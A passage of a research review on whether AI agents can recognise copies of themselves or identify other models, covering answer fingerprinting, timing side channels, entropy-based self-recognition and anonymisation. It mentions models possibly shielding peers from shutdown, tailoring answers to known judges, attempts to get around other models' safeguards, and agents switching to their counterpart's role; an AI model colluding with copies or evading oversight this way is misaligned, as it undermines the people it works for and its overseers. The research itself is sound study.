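A model's answers to requests for random items can help distinguish a copy from a different model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours, animals and similar items in four languages. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner then tested whether the spread of a model's answers could confirm its identity, using a threshold at which the method wrongly rejects the true model as often as it wrongly accepts a different one. The error rate was 23.3% with one combination of question type and language, 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 answers), and 7.3% with all 40. The improvement slowed sharply after about 16 to 24 combinations, possibly because the remaining errors involve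 models that answer alike.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, got much more information from a single reply. They asked models to choose 294 integers between 1 and 355 on instinct, and trained a classifier on 3,525 such lists. The classifier picked the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases from one new list, and in 97.1% from four. It used the order of the numbers as well as their frequency, so it did not have to treat them as independent.

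An agent in a negotiation lacks the data that both methods require. Bruckner needed reference samples from the model in question, and Meng and colleagues needed thousands of labelled lists. Their results show that the answers contain enough information to identify a model, but not that a model can use this information itself. An agent can't rely on its impression of similarity either, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) found that models tend to rate other models' reasoning as highly similar to their own.

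### When copies differ and strangers match

The 60% in the worked example holds only for a counterpart with the same policy. The wholesaler's agent, which has a different prompt, will probably match the manufacturer's less often. Ballestero and colleagues found that instances of one model agreed less when given different personas, each with an age, occupation and education taken from a human participant, but still agreed more than people do. Questions about brackets would be especially bad probes here, because the two prompts give the agents opposite interests in the answer.

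White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained classifiers that identified the model behind an agent with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation, without seeing its prompt. Telling whether two agents had the same prompt was harder. When the prompts were new to the method, it ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 77% of the time, rising to 94% with 50 conversations per agent. It is therefore easier for an outside investigator to establish that two agents are copies than that they share a policy.

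Sampling adds noise that the agent can't remove. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, copies agreed more at lower temperatures, but Parikh found that 47 of 105 services ignored a request for temperature 0, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Copies may also give different answers if only one of them reasons first, since 22 of the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on.

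Models with the same name can behave differently. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of an agent would need the same quantization as well as the same base model, surrounding software and prompt. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes them slightly. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that offered the same model through different providers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance between their answers was 0.23, compared with 0.14 for two samples from one model and 0.46 for two different models. But ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance was 0.72, between two services offering the same small Llama model. A provider might have updated the weights or quantized them more heavily, and an agent that met such a counterpart would have good reason to judge it a different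 model.

Products with different names may also share a model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.14 away from an open Qwen model, no further than a model usually is from itself. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that an older Palmyra model and Google's text-unicorn gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the two. Neither result proves that the weights are the same. But if two products do share a model, an agent could correctly identify a copy by comparing answers, even though the product names differ.

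Related models are an intermediate case. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilled models, which learn from another model's output, and lightly fine-tuned versions of a single base model can still be distinguished. How well this works depends on how similar the models are and how much evidence the text contains, and one-word answers may contain too little. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared unusual answers and could not identify a single pair, related or not, whose overlap went beyond the models' general habits. Such overlap between related models showed up only after Parikh pooled whole families. A negotiating agent has just one counterpart, so it can't pool in this way.

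### Can reply time identify a copy?

Stoytchev's robot recognised its own arm partly by the delay between sending a command and seeing the arm move. An AI agent's reply has no such characteristic delay. The request may wait in a queue. The model then processes the prompt, which takes longer if the conversation is long, and generates any hidden reasoning and the answer one token at a time. The speed of each step depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. Tool calls and the network add more time.

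Response time is weak evidence of whether two agents run the same model, because it also depends on the provider. If one provider generates 100 tokens a second and another generates 50 with the same weights, a 300-token offer takes three seconds from the first and six from the second. If the first provider also has a three-second queue, both replies take six seconds, and so might a reply from a different model. Providers also save time by reusing their work on text that a model has already processed, as happened for 13.4% of requests in Bruckner's experiment. This reuse changes the delay but not the probabilities of the answers.

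The content of a reply affects its timing too, because some techniques for speeding up models work best on predictable text. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), an eavesdropper recorded the gaps between encrypted packets from GPT-3.5. A program using only these gaps identified with 94.7% accuracy whether the user had asked for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. A difference in timing between two agents may therefore mean only that they are writing different things.

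Researchers can remove this problem by giving every model the same prompt. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses this method and reports that the size, duration and spacing of bursts of encrypted traffic reliably identify models. But its measurements can't separate the time a model takes to generate tokens from the effects of the service that delivers them. The pattern may depend on the provider as much as on the weights, in which case a copy at another provider would not show it.

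In both experiments, an outside observer measured the timing. This would be much harder for a text agent, because it doesn't experience the wait between messages. It can learn about time only from timestamps in its context window or a tool such as a clock, and these usually give one figure for a whole reply, not the gaps between packets. It would also need a record of how long its own replies take, which its software may not provide. With timestamps, it could at least rule out some human counterparts, because a person can't type a 300-word counteroffer in three seconds.

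## Can language models recognise text they wrote?

An agent that learns little from its counterpart's answers or reply times can still examine the wording of the counterpart's messages. White and colleagues trained classifiers that identified the model behind an agent from wording alone. To test whether a model can recognise its own wording, researchers have either asked it who wrote a text or measured how its predictions change as it reads.

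### Judging one text or choosing between two

Researchers use two formats to ask a model directly about authorship. In the individual format, the model sees one text and answers whether it wrote it. In the pairwise format, it sees two texts, one it wrote in another session and one by someone else, and picks its own. The manufacturer's agent is in the same situation as a model in the individual format, because it receives one offer from the wholesaler and has no second version to compare it with.

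A model can score well in either format without recognising its own text. A model that always picks the better of two answers will usually be right when the other writer is a weaker model and wrong when it is a stronger one. A model that writes long answers can succeed by picking the longer text, unless the other model is equally wordy. Position also affects the choice. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* that Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer on a list and Llama 3 8B the first, and that longer answers strengthened these preferences.

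Showing each pair of texts in both orders cancels the effect of position. Length and quality are harder to remove because they are part of how a model writes. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 3 8B became worse at picking out its own text once the researchers had evened out the lengths.

### Models tend to claim the better answer

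Davidson and colleagues based their test on the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

On some questions, a model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, usually because the answer had a telltale opening, refusal or layout. But at most five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Weaker models regularly chose stronger models' answers over their own, while stronger models chose their own. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written. They found no consistent self-recognition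 and concluded that the models were looking for the best answer.

St. Amand and colleagues measured how much of the apparent recognition comes from the quality of the text. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and compared the models' Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. When a model had to pick its own text from two in a user message, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it outranked the other writer. Accuracy fell below chance when the other writer ranked higher.

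The same analysis estimates each model's accuracy against a writer with an equal rating, which removes much of the quality clue. These estimates, in percent, are for four of the models without step-by-step reasoning. The averages cover all the models tested in each format, and chance is 50%.

| Model | Two texts in a user message | One text in a user message | Two texts in the model's own turns | One text in the model's own turn |
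|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 62 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78 | 51 | 72 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53 | 60 | 52 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 53 | 69 | 52 |
| Average | 60 | 54 | 60 | 52 |

Some recognition therefore remains, although St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness. Models differ widely, and a good score in one format doesn't guarantee one in another. Qwen had the highest estimate of any model when two texts appeared in a user message, but was close to chance when it saw one text at a time.

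The second column is closest to a negotiating agent's situation, since the agent receives single messages from outside. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often and each message is an independent test, Claude Opus 4.1 would need about 48 messages to move from a 10% to a 95% belief that it is facing a copy, as in the earlier examples, and an average model would need about 400.

Accuracy generally rose with rating, so newer models may do better. But general ability doesn't reliably predict accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest-rated model, scored only 53% on single texts in a user message.

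### When a model says no to almost everything

Bai and colleagues got worse results with a harder test. Each of their ten models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. Only one in ten was its own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

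A score below 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own writing. A model that claimed to have written 30% of its own texts and 15% of the others would score only 79.5%, even though it was twice as likely to claim its own. St. Amand and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model's own texts and other texts equal weight, so that always answering "no" scores 50%.

When asked whether they had written a text, GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said yes, while GLM said yes to nearly half of the texts, whoever had written them. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. On the long texts, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Adding the list of possible writers to the yes/no question made little difference.

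When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models always named the right family, and GLM called itself Claude half the time. The models' written reasoning points to causes of their errors other than confusion about their own identity. They often treated good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. In another case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written the text and used that phrase more than any other model.

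Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may train their models not to claim authorship. A model may therefore answer "no" because of caution, a mistaken idea of how it writes, or training.

### Human writing is easier to rule out

Some of the better results come from tests in which the other writer is a person. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from human ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 18 models in *AwarenessBench*. Each model continued a short human text, then saw its own continuation and the human one, labelled as the work of two entities. In half the trials it had to say which entity it was, and in the other half it had to match a new pair of texts to the two entities.

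Other results in the benchmark imply an average self-recognition score of at most about 73%, where chance is 50%. Even that may overstate self-recognition, because a model can match the new pair to the labelled examples by style, without knowing which style is its own.

Context can help in a similar way. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another edit part of it, then asked the first model to find the edited part. Six models did this better than chance, though less well in longer stories. They could compare the edited passage with the text around it, but the wholesaler's offer comes with no surrounding text.

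Llama 3.1 70B was much better at telling its own text from people's than from other models'. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed it 20 of its own one-sentence news summaries and 20 by people, one at a time, and it was 90% accurate. In the test by St. Amand and colleagues, its estimated accuracy was 52.5% when it judged single texts, some its own and some by equally rated models. The two tests also used different prompts and texts, but much of the apparent self-recognition in the first may be the ability to tell an AI assistant's writing from a person's. An agent with only that ability could rule out a human sales clerk but could not distinguish a copy of itself from a rival company's model.

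### Predictions change when a model reads its own text

A model produces a prediction of the next token at every point in a text, including text that it only reads. Researchers can therefore look for signs of recognition without asking it anything. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of these predictions, which is how spread out they are. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

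H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

measured in nats. If an offer has reached the words "free" and the model expects "delivery" with 80% probability and "shipping" with 20%, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Equal probabilities would give 0.69 nats, and complete certainty would give zero.

Five models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?". Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as if they were its own replies. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing unusually predictable prose can't explain this, because its answers would then have produced the lowest entropy in all five models.

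The gap between models' own text and other models' text grew steadily with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion.

The effect also depends on training. A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly written by others, and not yet to act as an assistant. When the base version of Llama 3.1 70B read the same answers, its predictions had almost the same entropy on the assistant version's text as on other models' text.

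G. and Lindsey also report a much larger contrast for the assistant version of Llama, which had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But these texts differ in format and subject as well as authorship, so the smaller gaps between models are better evidence of self-recognition.

### The role of surprise

The effect comes partly from how well each incoming token fits the model's last prediction. The surprise of a token is S = −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave it. In the example, "delivery" has a surprise of 0.22 nats and "shipping" 1.61. The entropy, which is the probability-weighted average surprise, is 0.50 nats, so "delivery" is less surprising than average and "shipping" is more so.

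G. and Lindsey tested what happens next by adding one token at a time to a fixed text, choosing some likely tokens and some unlikely ones, and measuring the new entropy H′. The change roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The first term on the right is the response to surprise. In the example, (S − H)/H is about −0.55 for "delivery" and +2.2 for "shipping", so "delivery" makes the model more confident about what follows and "shipping" makes it less confident. The second term, β, is the change that happens even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

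The strength of the response, a, was similar in the base model and the assistant version, so this part of the mechanism exists before assistant training. The two versions differed in β, which was close to zero when either read web text but strongly negative when the assistant version was starting a reply in a chat. There, its entropy fell even without an unusually predictable token.

When a model reads text it sampled at a temperature of 1, its surprise at each word equals, on average, the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions. Another writer more often chooses words to which the model assigned a low probability, and each such word makes the model's next predictions less certain. Artificially strengthening the model's internal signal of surprise raised its entropy, which supports a causal link between the two.

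Surprise is probably only part of the explanation. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model may also recognise its own style or the character it usually plays. They don't know how the surprise signal changes the entropy.

### What happens when the text is in the user's turn

The comparison of five models put every text in the assistant's turn, where a model's own words normally appear. An agent negotiating with a copy of itself would receive the copy's messages in the user's turn or as tool results, so a relevant test would put the text there.

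G. and Lindsey ran that test on Llama 3.1 70B. They placed its own answers and those of the four other models in the user's turn. Its entropy was still clearly lowest on its own answers, though the gap was smaller than in the assistant's turn. The base version showed no such gap with the same texts in the same position, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict.

A model needs the right kind of training to recognise its own text, as OLMo-3 32B shows. Its developers released the base model and a version from each of three later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

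| Latest training stage | Entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other models' text | About the same as on other models' text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Direct preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

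After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident on its own text only when that text was labelled as its own. In the user's turn the effect reversed, so a message from a copy would have made the model's predictions less certain than a message from a stranger. The model became more confident on its own text in the user's turn only after the next training stage. The first two stages both used fixed examples, so a model can become sensitive to its own output without practising on it.

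Most commercial assistants also receive some training on preferences or rewards, so the later training stages are probably the better guide to them. However, these results come from one model, and the texts were short answers to general questions. G. and Lindsey did not test conversations in which a model's own text alternates with documents, tool results and other agents' messages, as it would in a negotiation.

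### Copies that play different characters

The two bracket agents have different prompts, which could hide the resemblance between them. G. and Lindsey examined this by telling models to play characters. When all five models wrote and read as pirates, or all as scientists, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's entropy was higher when it wrote as one character and read as another than when the characters matched. It was lowest when Llama wrote and read as the Assistant, the default character that its training had shaped.

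G. found a similar pattern in Llama's answers about authorship. Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries while playing 22 different characters. G. then asked it who wrote each summary, both as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, and measured the probability it gave to the answer "Me". As the Assistant, it gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own ordinary summaries and 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

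All these summaries came from the same weights, so the Assistant can fail to recognise a copy of itself if the copy's prompt is unusual enough. It also claimed summaries by the base version of Llama as its own with similar confidence, although that version has different weights and so is not a copy. Its answers seem to depend more on whether a text sounds like something the Assistant could have written than on which weights produced it.

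Characters usually recognised their own writing, with an average probability of 0.78, but they also claimed each other's. Llama playing a pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while Llama playing the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

To explain these judgements, G. compared several ways of predicting them from entropy. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor was how much lower the entropy on a text was when Llama read it as that character instead of as the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well overall. A pirate may therefore claim a dragon's text because it sounds more like a pirate than like the Assistant, even if it sounds even more like a dragon. This explanation is based on correlations, which don't establish how the model reaches its answer.

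The wholesaler's agent has a businesslike prompt, so it is probably closer to the librarian than to the pirate. If so, the manufacturer's agent might accept the wholesaler's messages as text it could have written itself, but it might equally accept messages from another company's polite, businesslike assistant.

### Why a model can react to its own text and still not identify it

Llama 3.1 70B's predictions had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, even when the text appeared in the user's turn. Yet its accuracy was close to chance when it was shown a single text and asked whether it had written it. One reason is that the model may not be able to use this low entropy when it answers a question.

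Low entropy is also an ambiguous clue to authorship. Llama's entropy was very low on famous passages, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, because it had memorised them, but it correctly denied writing them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that human summaries were often more predictable to Ministral 3 8B than its own. A model that judged authorship by predictability alone would make mistakes in both cases.

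The format also affects the two kinds of recognition differently. The entropy gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. But when St. Amand and colleagues asked models about a single text in that position, the estimates for all 12 models in the comparison were within five percentage points of chance.

Some explicit reports of authorship rely on a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests such as "Think of a food" and sometimes started its reply with words such as "Haggis is". They warned the model that this might happen and afterwards asked whether someone else had written the opening. When the opening had been inserted, Llama put the probability of insertion at 0.56 to 0.99 in five subject areas.

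To find out how Llama detected the insertion, the researchers replaced its stored internal data for "Think of a food" with data from "Describe haggis", so that the inserted opening matched what Llama now appeared to have intended. It then stopped reporting the insertion. When they made the same replacement for a reply that Llama had started itself, about a food it had chosen, it reported an insertion that had never happened. Both replacements worked even when the researchers made them after the reply was finished, so Llama was comparing the reply with its earlier intention only when it had to give a verdict.

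The part of the change related to entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models that check their output against what they had intended to produce. This check can't identify a copy's message, because the agent never intended to write it.

A model may use both kinds of information when asked who wrote a separate text. G. could make Llama classify almost any summary as its own or not its own by changing internal activity related to entropy, but no single measure of that activity predicted its ordinary answers well. The model seems to combine several clues, so the quality of the text, a tendency towards cautious answers and assumptions about other models could outweigh a real signal of authorship.

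Training can improve models' answers about whether they wrote a text. St. Amand and colleagues used small sets of examples to train three models to claim their own text, and the models generally improved in formats and subjects outside their training. But this doesn't prove that the training uncovered a hidden ability in the models to recognise themselves, because training models to claim a different model's text also transferred to new formats.

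## Can a model tell which model it is talking to?

An agent that can't recognise its own writing could still identify a copy by working out which model its counterpart runs on and comparing that with what it knows about its own model. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the first step interlocutor awareness, the ability to infer the identity and characteristics of a conversation partner.

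### Naming the family behind one reply

Choi and colleagues tested nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model answered a question, and another read the answer and chose one of the five families or "cannot identify". The tasks covered three kinds of evidence:

- For reasoning patterns, the models solved maths problems and completed Python code.
- For linguistic style, they summarised news articles and replied to chat messages.
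- For alignment preferences, they answered questions about elections and judged moral situations.

Models from other families recognised GPT mostly by its style and reasoning, and Llama mostly by its style. Preferences helped them identify Claude more than they helped them identify other models. In one example, DeepSeek R1 correctly attributed a news summary to Claude because of academic phrasing such as "This document summarizes". Llama 3.3 wrongly attributed the same summary to Llama because it was concise and formal, as most AI summaries are.

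Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably identify members of their own family, and many did so more than 90% of the time. But a model that named its own family for every text would score 100% on this measure. The F1 score also penalises false claims:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of a family's texts that the model attributes to that family, and P is the share of those attributions that are right. On maths problems, GPT models scored 0.37 for GPT texts. Two of the nine writers were GPT models, so a model that always answered "GPT" would have R = 1 and P = 2/9, which gives an F1 score of 0.36. In a further test, GPT models scored no more than 0.07 for any other family, as they would if they rarely named one. Claude models were more discriminating, with 0.42 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.26 for Mistral, but they scored zero for DeepSeek.

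Much of the apparent recognition of relatives may therefore come from a tendency to name one's own family. An agent that always did this would be right about copies of itself but wrong about every model from another family.

In three further experiments, Choi and colleagues told models which model they were dealing with, to test whether they would use the information. Models that explained maths problems to a weaker model raised its accuracy by up to 10% when they knew its name. When models knew which model would judge their answers, the judge usually preferred those answers to ones they had written for an anonymous judge. Knowing a model's name did not clearly help other models get around its safeguards. Models can therefore know useful things about a named model even if they can't identify it from its text.

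### Questioning a live partner

In a conversation, an agent can ask revealing questions. Choi and colleagues let models chat for up to three turns but did not allow them to ask directly who their partner was. Most models identified their partners more accurately after more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently.

The scoring was generous because it measured the chance that at least one of *k* conversations, drawn from 20, ended in a correct answer. With *k* = 10, a model that was right in four of the 20 would score 96%, even though four in 20 is little better than guessing among the six possible families. The manufacturer's agent has only one conversation with the wholesaler's agent, so such a score would overstate its chance of being right.

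*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that comes closer to measuring whether a model can recognise a copy of itself. A model questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another instance of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it. The imitator passes if the questioner's accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above chance.

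Nine language models played this game, and they ranked much as they do on standard benchmarks. The questioners looked for stylistic signatures but also set science and logic problems. A weak imitator might fail because it can't solve these problems, so a questioner can succeed by noticing a difference in ability without recognising anything specific to itself.

In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 asked its partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness". Gemini admitted that it was performing. Opus found the admission suspiciously well judged but still decided that it was talking to a copy of itself.

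Mitropolsky and colleagues also point out that agents could recognise each other by a password stored in their configuration, unless an imitator could first ask a real copy for it. The two bracket agents have no shared password, because different companies wrote their prompts. Even a matching password wouldn't show that two agents were the same model, since different models can be given the same configuration.

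### What hiding the names achieves

Removing model names from the messages that agents exchange is an obvious way to stop them from identifying each other. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this on a system that uses several models to analyse political statements. One concern was that models might protect other models from being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed the same statements five times under the same prompt. Dietrich then removed the identity labels and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of the four models had written each analysis.

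Claude correctly identified which of four models had written an analysis 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It recognised 97% of Gemini's analyses, 79% of its own, 62% of GPT's and 44% of Mistral's. Dietrich considers the 79% tentative evidence of self-recognition, partly because Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the analyses, scored close to chance on a smaller sample. But Claude recognised Gemini's analyses more often than its own, and Llama may be worse at the task.

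Claude's scores imply that it also claimed about 9% of the other models' analyses as its own. It was therefore about 8.5 times as likely to claim an analysis it had written as one another model had written. If each analysis were an independent test, a Claude agent would need about four to raise its estimate of the probability that the author was Claude from 10% to 95%. In the test by St. Amand and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 would have needed about 48 messages for the same increase. Dietrich's task was easier in that the four candidates came from four companies, Claude had a list of them, and Dietrich did not adjust for the quality of the writing.

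Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6% when Dietrich gave it 40 labelled examples. Evidently it could already tell the texts apart but could not match each style to its model without the examples. A negotiating agent would not have labelled examples of other models' offers.

A companion paper, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), compared the system's scores with model names visible and with the names replaced by "[anonymized]". Dietrich reports that full anonymisation reduced identity bias but did not eliminate it. Hiding names in only one part of the system gave misleading results, because biases in different parts had opposite signs and partly cancelled out. The text can also reveal which model wrote it. GPT-5.2 keeps using the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them.

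As a remedy, Dietrich proposes paraphrasing the text before another model sees it. White and colleagues tried this on the harder problem of matching conversations from agents with the same model and prompt. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote every message, their classifier made more mistakes on single pairs of conversations. But with ten pairs, it still ranked a matching set above a non-matching one 94% of the time.

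### How much identity the text contains

Trained classifiers show how much a model could in principle learn from a counterpart's text. White and colleagues identified models with a simple classifier that counts words, character sequences and punctuation marks, and combines the counts with fixed weights. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports similar accuracy from single replies, even when the classifier was given only the first 800 characters. Dietrich also trained a small language model, which needed about 440 labelled texts to approach its best performance.

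| Who identified the author | Candidates | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language models, tested by Bai and colleagues | 10 models | About 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without examples | 4 models | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 40 examples | 4 models | 99.6% | 25% |
| Dietrich's trained classifier, on new statements | 4 models and "unknown" | 98% (F1) | 20% |
| White and colleagues' classifier | 6 models | 98% | 17% |
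| Classifier in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* | 5 systems | 98% | 31.5%, by always naming the most common |

The texts and candidates differ from row to row, so small differences in the scores mean little. But a lack of information in the text can't explain why Bai and colleagues' models did no better than chance. The classifiers had labelled texts from every candidate, while those models had to rely on what they had learned about each other in training.

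### Famous names and wrong names

The preference for GPT and Claude in the test by Bai and colleagues suggests that models have learned mostly about famous models. Models often guessed GPT-4.1 regardless of who had written the text. GPT-4.1 also always identified itself as the author of its own texts, but because models tend to name it anyway, it would often be right about itself by luck.

Recognition also depends on when the writer was released. Choi and colleagues found that models identified the right family 33.8% of the time if the writer came out before their own training data ended, and 14.9% if it came out later. Guessing among the five families would give 20%. A copy of the agent always belongs to the later group, because a model's training data is collected before its release. That data may cover older models in the agent's family, and later training may have included the agent's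 own output, but neither can include what people published about the agent after its release. Bai and colleagues report a case in which GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a candidate on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model yet.

An agent that identifies its counterpart correctly can still misjudge whether it is talking to a copy of itself if it is mistaken about its own name. The survey *who do llms self identify as* tested 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without any standing instructions. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Errors were concentrated in a minority of models. About 8% of all answers were wrong, but the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time.

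Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. When three versions of Kimi, a Chinese model, misnamed themselves, they called themselves Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, suggests two causes for wrong names: training data contains many conversations with well-known assistants, and some developers may have trained their models on a rival's output.

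A Kimi agent that believes it is Claude could mistake a real Claude for a copy of itself and another Kimi for a different model. If two Kimi agents both introduced themselves as Claude, they would correctly conclude that they shared a model, but for the wrong reason. A company can prevent some of these errors by stating the model's name in the agent's prompt, but the agent still has to infer its counterpart's identity.

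### When partners grow alike

Conversation can make two different models look more similar. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran over 2,500 conversations between agents with opposing roles, such as a customer and a hotel. Sometimes an agent switched to its partner's role. For example, a customer's agent might start proposing room packages as if it worked for the hotel.

Agents began to mirror their counterparts in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and on average this started around the seventh or eighth turn. Models that reasoned before answering did it almost as often as others (32.8% compared with 37.7%). Requiring agents to state their role in every reply cut the rate to about 9% in the models tested. Most pairings joined different models, so mirroring does not show that two agents are copies.

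Shekkizhar and colleagues measured changes of role, but other research shows that writing style changes too. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models adapt to the other speaker's style, often at least as much as people do. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations, the model adapted more than its users did. Two different models that adapt to each other could therefore start to sound like copies.

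A partner's influence on an agent's style seems to have little effect on identification, at least for classifiers. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) had different assistants talk to the same simulated user and trained classifiers to identify the assistant from the user's messages alone. When choosing between two assistants, the classifiers averaged 51% to 55% accuracy on longer conversations, barely above chance. They were right 98% to 99% of the time when given the assistants' own messages.

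That signature can become clearer as a conversation goes on. A classifier in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) identified models with 59% accuracy from their second answers and 85% from their fourth. But when White and colleagues matched agents by model and prompt together, excerpts from the first six turns of a conversation were easier to match than later ones. The results may differ because the prompt's influence fades while the model's habits remain. If so, later messages would be better evidence that two agents are copies, and earlier ones that they have the same instructions.

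### Why the right family is not enough

Suppose 10% of the agents that the manufacturer's agent might meet are copies of it, and another 20% run on other models from the same family. Even if the agent always identified the family correctly, a match would raise the probability that its counterpart is a copy only from 10% to 33%.

Models are much worse at identifying an exact model than its family. Choi and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the exact names of four models, all released before its training data ended. It was right 26% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 13% for a Mistral model, and never for Llama 3.1 or for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from its own family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models nearly always named their own family correctly, but none gave its own exact model name.

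Dietrich's experiment couldn't test this distinction because it included only one model from each company. White and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS model with 95% accuracy.

Even an agent that identified the exact model would not know its counterpart's prompt, so it would not know whether the two share a policy. White and colleagues could tell which of two known prompts an agent had with 91% accuracy on average, but accuracy did not get much above 63% when there were more candidates. Summarising a prompt changed the agent's behaviour enough for them to tell the two versions apart with nearly 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 80% when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, so they developed an alternative that compares two conversations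 directly.

They tried that alternative on the customer service assistants of five airlines, after disguising the airlines' names and destinations. With many excerpts, it ranked conversations with the same assistant above conversations with different assistants 93% of the time. But airlines don't disclose which models their assistants run on, so a mismatch could mean a different model or only a different prompt. An agent that used this method to compare its counterpart's messages with its own could fail to recognize a copy of itself because the copy had another company's prompt.

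## Can an agent pick out its own actions by testing what comes back?

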